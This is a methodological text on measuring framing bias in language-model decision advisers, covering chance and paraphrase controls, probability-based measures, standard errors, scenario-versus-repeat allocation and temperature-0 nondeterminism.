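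A scale can reveal small changes that a forced choice hides, much as Jev's probabilities do, but it also gives the tester another way to get the direction of an effect wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on six biases, using five decision scenarios per bias and answer scales of 7 or 11 options. The framing score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. A positive score means that the model's answers moved in the same direction as people's. The average score was −0.336, equivalent to two steps in the opposite direction on a seven-point scale, and all seven models had negative scores.

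This is hard to reconcile with Chandramouli and Gernand's results, where all six models shifted in the same direction as people. Kraishan used different scenarios, models and answer format, and the study does not identify the cause of the discrepancy. The sign of the score also depends on a direction code for each scenario and on flipping the scale in some prompts, so a coding error could make an ordinary framing effect look reversed. A tester who uses a scale should read a few raw answers from each wording and check by hand which way they moved.

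### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 American adults and of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the imaginary chooser's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. Comparisons of open models with and without mathematical training, such as the two forms of Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the groups.

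Ge and colleagues' conclusion that only the conversational models are sensitive to framing rests on a score called frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares choosing a given option in the gain and loss versions. The score is highest when the two shares add up to 100%. A model that always chooses the option in the gain version therefore has to reject it every time in the loss version to count as consistent. This is the opposite of description invariance, which requires the two shares to be equal. Applying the formula to some familiar cases makes the problem clear:

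| Case | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same choice | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A coin toss every time | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| A complete switch | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| The 1981 disease problem | 72% | 22% | 0.94 |

The students in the disease problem, with their framing gap of 50 points, would come out as almost perfectly consistent.

The formula makes sense for Ge and colleagues' prompts because their loss versions reverse the payoffs. Their appendix lists three pairs of options, and the loss version adds the word "lose" to each. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The gamble's expected value is 4,000 in the gain version and -4,000 in the loss version, so someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble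 in the first and the sure option in the second. The other two pairs also have unequal expected values, 33 against 32.64 and 0.7 against 0.8. The comparison therefore tests reflection, in which the outcomes themselves change, rather than framing.

This may explain why, to the surprise of Ge and colleagues, people seemed less affected by framing than conversational models were. People who avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses will switch options between the two versions, which raises their score under the formula. The formula also penalises a cautious adviser who takes the certain 3,500 in both versions, although that adviser's attitude to risk is coherent. An adviser that always picks the first option listed would also score zero, and the conversational models were strongly affected by order.

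Ge and colleagues' study is good evidence that reasoning models tend to maximise expected value, but it does not settle whether they are immune to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand nevertheless left reasoning models out of their own test partly because of this study. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases when only the wording differed. Zhang and colleagues' questions left more to judgement, though, because they gave a probability of success but no payoffs from which to calculate an expected value.

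### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues asked for each answer in three ways: the letter alone, the letter with one brief sentence of explanation, and the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for a sentence of explanation moved most models closer to maximising expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with the letter alone. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed noticeably when the prompt asked for mathematics.

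The position of the explanation can also affect which letter the model chooses. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons that come after the letter can't affect it, although the request for them can. Zhang and colleagues' format put the recommendation first and the reasoning last. If a real adviser explains the options before recommending one, the test should use that order. To find out whether explaining changes the framing gap, a tester needs to run the same pairs in both orders. Ge and colleagues did not separate the effects of deciding first and explaining first.

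Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced the stated probabilities in the prompt with a list of 20 or 100 past results. The conversational models moved much further from maximising expected value when given these lists. Decision-support tools often work from similar records, so a tester may want to include them. A random list rarely matches the stated probability exactly. In Ge and colleagues' illustration, an option with a 70% chance of $100 produces 15 wins in 20 trials, which is 75%. Both prompts in a framing pair should therefore use the same list, with each saved amount converted into the matching loss.

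### How much reasoning the model actually does

Many providers let the user set a limit on how much a model reasons, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Kraishan requested four limits and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used on average:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
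| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned appreciably more as the reasoning limit rose. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's limits into a general effort level, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. The other two models reasoned even at a limit of zero. Reporting only the requested limits would suggest differences that mostly didn't exist, so the results should include the tokens used.

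No model's bias reliably shrank as the model reasoned more, and reasoning models showed no less bias than their non-reasoning counterparts. These results pool six biases, and only five of the 30 scenarios concerned framing, so a moderate reduction in framing bias could have gone unnoticed. In the choice-and-price experiment, agreement was better at higher reasoning settings, but a large disagreement remained. Reasoning may reduce some kinds of inconsistency, but the tester has to measure whether it reduces framing effects.

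The token limit on the whole response also matters. If a model reaches it while still reasoning, it never gives a recommendation, and the missing answers may come mostly from the harder prompts. Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,500 tokens for six of their models and 8,192 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which writes out its reasoning, but still had to exclude 21 of Qwen3-VL-235B's responses for lacking a complete final answer. The tester should use the same limit for both wordings and count missing answers separately for each.

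### Newer models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested how far such settings affect four recent models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens, here a kind of play money, and a certain amount from 5 to 15. The researchers estimated the certain amount at which each model was indifferent, then changed the answer format, the order of the options and whether the model saw all eleven amounts together. The table gives the largest difference that each change made, in play-money tokens:

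| Model | Answer format | Option order | Amounts together or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stable choices. The paper's text describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models, but its figures show it is the least stable. Order and format hardly affect the other three models' choices in this task. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to their tendency to maximise expected value.

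That habit could also make a framing test with equal expected values misleading. In a related comparison of OpenAI models, the full-size GPT-5.6 had an indifference point of 9.49 tokens for a gamble worth 10 on average. The simplest explanation is that it gambles when the certain amount is 9 and takes the certain amount when the two options tie at 10. If loss wording reversed only the choice at the tie, the framing gap could be as large as 100 points, even though the advice would change only when the options were equally good on average.

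Varying the sure amount separates this case from a more serious one. For the 900 orders, the tester would add prompts in which the sure option saves 350 or 370 orders instead of 360, with matching losses of 550 and 530. If the two wordings receive the same advice at 350 and 370 but different advice at 360, the effect of the wording is too small to outweigh a 10-order difference in either direction. If the advice still differs at 350 or 370, the wording is changing the advice even though one option has a higher expected value.

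## Separating the frame from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Suppose a model gives different answers to the two wordings in 42 of 100 pairs. That doesn't by itself show a framing effect, because the model might also change its answer when it is given the same prompt twice, or when the prompt is reworded but the frame stays the same. A tester needs a control for each possibility. Identical repeats give the model the same prompt in new conversations. Paraphrase controls change the wording but keep the meaning and the frame, so a gain-worded prompt still describes orders saved.

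### Flips expected from chance

Take a model that recommends the sure option with probability p under both wordings, and otherwise the gamble. Two independent responses disagree if the first recommends the sure option and the second the gamble, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. The expected flip rate is therefore

2p(1 − p)

If a model ignores the frame and picks a given option with probability p = 0.7 each time, two independent answers will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs on average. It could therefore produce 42 flips in 100 pairs without any framing effect. The rate peaks at 50% when p = 0.5 and falls to 18% at p = 0.9. Equal expected values are meant to make the choice close, so they can also make chance flips more common.

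Now suppose the wording does matter, and the model recommends the sure option with probability p under gain wording and q under loss wording. The expected flip rate then follows the formula used earlier to compare choices with prices:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The tester compares the flip rate with the average same-prompt disagreement for the two wordings, which is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The flip rate exceeds this average by (p − q)², the square of the framing gap. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the flip rate is 44% and the same-prompt disagreement is 40%. The framing gap is 20 points, but the difference is only 4 (0.2² = 0.04). The raw flip rate overstates the frame's influence, and the difference understates it.

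The difference is still useful across many scenarios because squared gaps can't cancel out. If loss wording lowers the sure option's share by 30 points in half the scenarios and raises it by 30 in the other half, the overall framing gap is zero, but the flip rate exceeds same-prompt disagreement by 9 points.

To estimate both rates, the tester compares every gain-worded response with every loss-worded response to the same scenario, and every response with the other responses to its own prompt. Ten responses to each prompt give 100 comparisons between frames and 45 within each prompt. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons with three repeats and found 34.3% disagreement between frames and 7.1% between responses to the same prompt.

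Setting the temperature to 0 removes most disagreement between repeats of the same prompt, but it doesn't make the remaining flips between wordings meaningful. A model that gives the sure option a 51% probability under one wording and 49% under another could then flip every time the two wordings are compared. A harmless rewording might easily cause that two-point shift, and repeating identical prompts would never reveal this. Taking the majority answer from many repeats has the same drawback.

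### Flips caused by any rewording

Suppose a tester writes two gain-worded versions of the order prompt, and the model recommends the sure option 90% of the time for one and 70% for the other. For two loss-worded versions, the shares are 60% and 40%. The expected disagreement is then:

| Responses compared | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same prompt | 39% |
| Same frame, different wording | 43% |
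| Different frames | 50% |

Most of the 50% would occur without any change of frame. Chance flips affect the framing gap less, because flips in opposite directions cancel out on average, but the gap still depends on the tester's wording. The average gap here is 30 points, but a tester with only one prompt per frame could get a gap as small as 10 (70 − 60) or as large as 50 (90 − 40).

Chandramouli and Gernand measured each model's framing gap with their original sentences and with two paraphrases. When the models saw only the scenario, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Each version had 60 runs per frame, so chance could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 50. Averaging over several versions of each frame is therefore safer than using one.

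### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Research on gender bias shows most clearly why the paraphrase control matters. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender was medically irrelevant. They swapped every gendered term, such as "he" for "she", and recorded how often a model changed its answer. They also tested paraphrasing one sentence while leaving the gender alone. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after gender swaps and 14.1% after paraphrases, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% would have looked like substantial gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was significant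 (p = 0.038) but much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or added colourful language. Testing the four edits on each question, with two models and five measures of change, made 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

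The count overstates the number of separate findings, because the five tests are different measures of the same edit on two questions. With 100 descriptions, the other 115 results can't rule out small effects. The method can detect large ones, though. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than after paraphrases.

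Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeating the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not differ detectably from paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the paraphrase control may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, applied the same control to kinds of framing other than gains and losses. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasise a particular value, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

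| Change | Flip rate after reframing | Flip rate after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a value | 39.9% | 18.0% |
| Time horizon | 30.2% | 23.3% |
| Vividness | 17.4% | 18.5% |

Without the last column, all three would look like framing effects. The results for value emphasis clearly exceed the control, but the comparison isn't entirely even because the researchers designed the reframing to push each model toward the option it had originally rejected, while the paraphrases pushed in no particular direction. One of their examples also changes a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization" into a "certain and absolute" one, which alters the facts as well as the emphasis.

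### Matching the amount of text changed

If a frame changes ten words, a paraphrase that replaces half the prompt is a poor control for it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of each patient description. As the share rose from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether to visit a clinic. Paraphrases that change too much text can therefore hide a real framing effect, and ones that change too little make ordinary sensitivity to wording look like a framing effect.

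They therefore measured how much of the text each edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed about the same share, allowing up to 50 attempts. GPT-5.2 managed this for 98% of the gender edits but often failed for the colourful and uncertain versions, which typically rewrote more than half the description. Every failed paraphrase changed too little, so the one effect that remained, colourful language in the smaller model, may be somewhat exaggerated.

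For the order prompts, changing the gain wording to the loss wording takes ten word edits, if each replacement, insertion or deletion counts as one. This paraphrase of the two gain-worded plans also takes ten:

> Plan A: We save exactly 360 of our 900 orders.
>
> Plan B: We have a 40% chance of saving all 900 orders and a 60% chance of saving none.

All ten edits are in the plan descriptions, where the frame also changes. Ten edits to the introduction would change as much text but might affect the recommendation less. The tester should make the same edits to the loss-worded prompt so each frame has its own control.

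Newer models may need less of this care. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) reworded the ethically important phrases in 50 clinical dilemmas and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models departed from their usual answer about 3% of the time when the prompt was repeated unchanged and less than 9% of the time when it was paraphrased, whether the paraphrase changed 20% of a phrase's words or all of them. Reversing the meaning, such as by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed many more answers. Testers should measure the control on the model they are testing, because a figure from an older or smaller model could be several times too high.

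### Probabilities instead of flips

Jev's answers showed that a model's probabilities can shift a lot without changing which of two options is more likely, and a flip rate misses such shifts. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, using measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

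In simulations based on the models' real outputs, this measure reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The difference was largest when nearly every answer was the same. The smaller Llama model answered yes to one MedPerturb question for 99 of the 100 patients, so very few answers were close enough to the line between yes and no to flip.

The same approach detected a real gender bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 did not change its answer. Yang and colleagues found the direction of the bias with a regression that coded swaps to female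 as +1 and swaps to male as −1. Divergences and flip rates measure how much answers change but not in which direction, so a framing test also needs a signed measure such as the framing gap.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines prompts that give a model two conflicting instructions of equal authority. It uses a distance that is easier to interpret, total variation distance, which is the share of responses that would have to change to make two distributions match. Changing how the prompt combined the instructions produced distances of 0.244 to 0.339, depending on the model, compared with 0.023 to 0.075 for paraphrases. However, the paraphrases varied only a connecting phrase, so they may have changed less text than the main comparison.

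When the tester has to estimate answer probabilities from repeats, small samples make any unsigned distance look larger than it is. If a model chooses the sure option 70% of the time, two sets of ten responses to the identical prompt will differ by about 16 points on average. The paraphrase control should therefore use the same number of repeats as the framing comparison, so that both distances are equally noisy. For answers longer than a single choice, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only sampled responses, which it converts into numerical representations of their meaning before comparing the two sets.

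### ICE-GUARD's 5% baseline

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models with ICE-GUARD, a set of 3,000 short decision problems in ten fields. Some pairs differed in a person's name, some in the prestige of a source, and some in framing, such as "95% of patients survived" against "5% of patients died". The average flip rate was 5.0% for framing and 2.2% for names and other demographic details, and they conclude that framing bias is the more serious problem.

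The paper also gives a noise baseline of about 5%. It comes from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". On average, then, reframing a problem changed the decision about as often as altering a comma did. The average also hides large differences between fields:

| Field | Framing flip rate |
|---|---|
| Finance | 20.4% |
| Content moderation | 6.6% |
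| Insurance | 5.6% |
| Hiring | 4.5% |
| Healthcare | 3.8% |
| Lending | 3.7% |
| Legal | 2.8% |
| Criminal justice | 1.8% |
| Customer service | 0.9% |
| Education | 0.0% |

Finance is well above the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.9% to 28.9%. Without it, the other nine fields average 3.3%.

A single baseline doesn't fit all ten fields, however. Education had no flips in about 110 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of flipping from noise alone, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The noise in education must be lower than 5%, and the noise in finance could be higher, perhaps because its problems are closer calls. Only 4.7% of finance's demographic pairs flipped, which is some evidence against higher noise there, but those pairs used different problems and may have changed fewer words. Each field had 30 of the 300 control pairs, so it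 would be possible to estimate a separate baseline for each, though imprecisely. Even separate baselines might be too low, because framing usually changes more text than a comma or a synonym.

Basu and Chakraborty define a stricter check but report no results from it. For each problem, they would make 20 random word substitutions of the same length as the real change, and count a "win" if the real change flipped the decision and the random ones did so less often on average. A win rate above 55% would confirm a systematic effect. But a problem counts as a win only if its decision flips, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate, and even finance would fail the check. Subtracting the average flip rate after random substitutions from the flip rate after reframing would avoid this problem. Paraphrases would also be a better comparison than random words, which can change the facts.

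They also examined the reasons the models gave, and classed 80% of all flips as "reasoned" because the two explanations did not imply each other. This doesn't rule out noise, because a model that picks a different option by chance will usually write a different explanation to go with it.

### Choosing the reference set

The result of a paraphrase control depends on which rewordings the tester includes. Yang and colleagues tried a second control, which added "A family member came with me to the appointment" to each description. On the question about managing at home, colourful language raised the smaller model's flip rate by 26 points more than this added sentence did, and by 17 points more than matched paraphrases did. Several effects of uncertain language were significant only when compared with the added sentence.

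Running more repeats won't show whether a difference comes from the frame or from ordinary sensitivity to wording, because with a large enough sample almost any rewording produces a statistically significant difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. Across about 169,000 responses to each version, the share answering yes was 87.0% with "RA Fisher" and 94.8% with "R.A. Fisher". The paper prints the second question with two different endings, so the full stops may not be the only change.

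Their solution is to list rewordings that the user considers equivalent and test whether a new prompt's answers fall outside the range those rewordings produce. The list for Fisher varied the title, the form of the name and a few other words. With this list, the test rarely flagged the added full stops, but it did flag a version that called Fisher a eugenicist. Collecting the responses took over 20 million calls, which cost about $200 on a small open model and would cost far more on a commercial one. The result also depends heavily on which rewordings are listed. If the sure option's share is 78% to 84% across four gain-worded versions, a loss-worded share of 62% is clearly outside the range. Adding one odd paraphrase with a share of 60% would put it inside.

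The tester should fix the list of paraphrases before collecting any answers, and run the same equivalence checks on each paraphrase as on the framed pairs. A paraphrase that changes the meaning raises the control's flip rate and can hide a framing effect. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a further check, which compares 30 responses to each original question with 30 responses to an altered version. Across 26 models, the alterations raised the number of correct answers about as often as they lowered it. A framing test has no correct answers, but the tester can check whether the paraphrases raise the sure option's share as often as they lower it. Passing this check doesn't prove that each paraphrase is neutral, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

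Whether a rewording changes the frame can depend on how the tester defines a frame. "We deliver exactly 360 of the 900 orders" describes the same outcome as "We save exactly 360" but doesn't suggest a rescue. If the tester treats both as gain wordings, a difference in the answers is part of the ordinary sensitivity to wording that the control measures, but if the tester treats the first as a more neutral frame, the same difference is a framing effect. Reporting the results with and without such borderline versions shows whether the conclusion depends on them.

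A good reference set only helps to identify why an answer changed. If an adviser changes its recommendation in 14% of cases after a gain-loss rewording and in 14% after any other rewording, the tester has no evidence that it is especially sensitive to framing. But two customers who describe the same problem differently may still get different advice, and a remedy that only standardises how gains and losses are worded would leave most of that inconsistency.

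## How many scenarios and how many repeats

Running the same framing test twice can give slightly different framing gaps, because a model's answers vary between repeats. The gap also changes with new scenarios, because wording matters more in some scenarios than in others. Extra repeats reduce only the uncertainty from varying answers, while extra scenarios also reduce the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. A tester with a fixed number of model calls should therefore usually use them on many scenarios with few repeats.

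### The standard error of the average gap

Suppose a model recommends the sure option 70% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording in the order scenario. Its true gap is 30 points in that scenario, but might be 5 in one about surgery and −10 in one about savings. T is the standard deviation of these true gaps across all the scenarios the tester could have used.

The tester sees only K repeats of each prompt. A response counts as 1 if it recommends the sure option and 0 otherwise. If it is 1 with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. Averaging K independent responses divides that variance by K. Let vG and vL be the average variance of one response under gain and loss wording. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the repeats contribute (vG + vL)/K to the variance of a scenario's measured gap. Differences between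 scenarios contribute T². Averaging over n independent scenarios divides the total by n, and the square root is the standard error:

standard error = √[(T² + (vG + vL)/K) / n]

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. In a framing test, the two wordings take the place of the two models.

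This example uses T = 0.25, or 25 points, and sets both response variances to 0.25, the highest possible value. The table shows three ways to allocate 240 calls. The middle columns give the standard error that each source of variation would produce alone.

| Design | From scenarios | From repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scenarios, 30 repeats per wording | 12.5 points | 6.5 points | 14 points |
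| 30 scenarios, 4 repeats per wording | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 8 points |
| 120 scenarios, 1 repeat per wording | 2.3 points | 6.5 points | 7 points |

Repeats contribute the same amount in every row because the total number of calls is the same. A tester who treated all 240 responses as independent would report 6.5 points for each design. That figure is nearly right for 120 scenarios but less than half the true value for four.

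### Choosing the number of repeats

For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, the standard error has to be about 2.55 points. With the same variances, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Repeats per wording | Scenarios | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 865 | 1,730 |
| 5 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 135 | 5,400 |

One repeat per scenario needs the fewest calls, but someone has to write and check 865 scenarios. Even with unlimited repeats, the tester would need 97 scenarios.

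The cheapest design depends on the cost of a scenario relative to a call. Let c be the cost of writing and checking one scenario, divided by the cost of one repeat in both wordings. The total cost is lowest when

K = √[c × (vG + vL) / T²]

Here (vG + vL)/T² is 8. If a program generates the scenarios and c is 1, the best number of repeats is about 3. If c is 10, it is about 9, which requires 182 scenarios. If two reviewers work through every pair by hand, c could reach 100 or more, which would justify nearly 30 repeats.

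The tester needs some repeats whatever the costs. With one response per prompt, the tester can still calculate the standard error of the average gap from the spread of the measured gaps, but can't tell how much of that spread comes from real differences between scenarios. The tester also can't measure how often the system answers the same prompt differently, or separate the scenarios in which wording matters from those in which the answer changed by chance.

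Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between repeats usually exceeded variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the repeats. When repeats vary more than questions, averaging a few answers to each question makes a comparison much more precise. But Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so the balance between the two kinds of variation could be different for framing gaps.

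A tester can estimate T, the standard deviation of the true gaps across scenarios, from a pilot. Same-prompt disagreement is 2p(1 − p), so half of it is the variance of one response. Suppose a pilot with 20 scenarios and ten repeats finds disagreement of 40% under gain wording and 36% under loss wording. The variances are then 0.20 and 0.18, and the repeats contribute 0.38/10 = 0.038 to the variance of each measured gap. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 32 points, their variance is about 0.102. Subtracting 0.038 leaves 0.064, and its square root gives a T of about 25 points. This estimate is rough. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the pilot is consistent with any T from about 15 to 42 points, so planning for a value above 25 is prudent.

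Data from an earlier study can help determine how many scenarios and repeats to use. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* describes drawing random subsets of an earlier dataset to see how the standard errors changed with the number of runs and trials. The earlier prompts were worded differently, and the researchers did not test whether the variances were similar for the new prompts.

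### Claims about new scenarios

Running each prompt hundreds of times shows precisely how a model answers those prompts. But with only four scenarios, the standard error of the average gap would still be 12.5 points if T, the standard deviation of the gap across scenarios, is 25, even with unlimited repeats. The Jev study collected 500 responses per condition but used only one scenario of each kind, so T can't be estimated from its data.

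In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark made a similar argument about experiments on people. Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for other materials of the same type, so they should treat the materials as a sample, just as they treat the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) applies this argument to studies that use language models in place of people. Extra repeats are not a substitute for extra participants either. Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that responses from one version of a model share the same parameters and training, so treating each response as a separate participant makes the confidence interval too narrow.

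If the claim is only about the scenarios in the test, the tester can drop T² from the formula. A hospital whose software sends an adviser the same three templates every day may want to know only how the adviser handles those three, and it can measure that well with hundreds of repeats. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance.

The formula also assumes that the scenarios represent the ones the tester wants to draw conclusions about. If the tester collects scenarios from papers that reported large framing effects, the average gap will probably be larger than the gap for ordinary requests, even if its standard error is small.

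### Several versions of one scenario

The n in the formula counts independent scenarios. If a tester writes the order scenario at four probabilities, the four pairs share a topic and most of their wording, so their gaps tend to be similar. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

Miller measured how much ignoring clusters understates the standard error. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the shared problems gave 1.62. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

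The usual way to plan for clusters is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the gaps of two pairs from the same scenario. Thirty scenarios at four probabilities make 120 pairs. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and the 120 pairs are worth only 48 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how large this loss can be. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74. Clustering mattered much less in a set of programming tasks, where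 the correlation between tasks from the same software project was about 0.03.

Framing scenarios made from a single template could behave like either case. If the model responds mainly to the words "save" and "lose", changing the topic will change little, and T will be small. If it responds to the topic, variants that change only the numbers will add little information. The pilot should therefore include several topics and at least two variants of each.

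The simplest safeguard is to average the gaps across all pairs made from the same scenario and use the number of scenarios as n. For example, Zhang and colleagues' main analysis covers 6,644 cases from 240 scenarios, so n would be 240.

Fixing the mix of topics in advance also helps. Qiu compared two kinds of samples from MATH-500, one in which the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied and one in which it stayed the same. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix varied and 99% when it was fixed. A tester who wants equal numbers of medical, financial and business scenarios should set those quotas before writing the scenarios.

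### Why pair the wordings

Using the same scenarios under both wordings also reduces the number of calls needed. If a model tends to choose the sure option in medical scenarios and the gamble in business ones, that preference affects both wordings and largely cancels out in the gap between them. If each wording had its own scenarios, the preference would add noise to the gap.

Miller illustrates the benefit of pairing with two models whose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Each score has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between scores on unrelated questions has a variance of 1/6. From these figures, the difference between scores on the same question has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, although Miller gives 1/9. Pairing halves the variance in this example, so a paired test needs half as many questions.

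### Temperature 0

Some testers run each prompt once with the temperature set to 0, which makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token. Identical prompts should then get identical answers, but they often don't. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts from one Qwen3 model. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

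The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the same numbers can give slightly different totals when added in a different order. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that keep the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts then matched. In a speed test, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard ones. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet can't install these routines or control other users' requests.

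Different hardware can also change the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size at temperature 0. Accuracy varied between the combinations, especially for reasoning models. Higher numerical precision removed nearly all the variation.

Most of these differences won't alter a recommendation. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, while its effect on those near 0 or 1 is negligible. A framing test with equal expected values is meant to produce close choices, so rounding is more likely to change its results than those of a test with obvious answers.

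According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores any temperature setting it receives. The request still succeeds, so a tester could report a result as "temperature 0" when the setting had no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. Sending a few prompts 20 times each would reveal the problem.

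Even if temperature 0 made answers perfectly repeatable, the average gap would not be much more certain, because small preferences would become absolute ones. Every scenario would then have a gap of −100, 0 or 100 points. Suppose that 30% of scenarios switch from the sure option to the gamble under loss wording and 10% switch the other way. The average gap is then 20 points, and T is 60. With 120 scenarios, the standard error is 5.5 points, and more repeats would not reduce it. At the ordinary temperature, with T at 25 and five repeats, the standard error would be 3.7 points.

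Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this reason, and Wang observed the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a programming test. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variation was between questions, and at 0.8 most was between repeats, while the total stayed about the same. The tester should use the same temperature that the adviser's users get.

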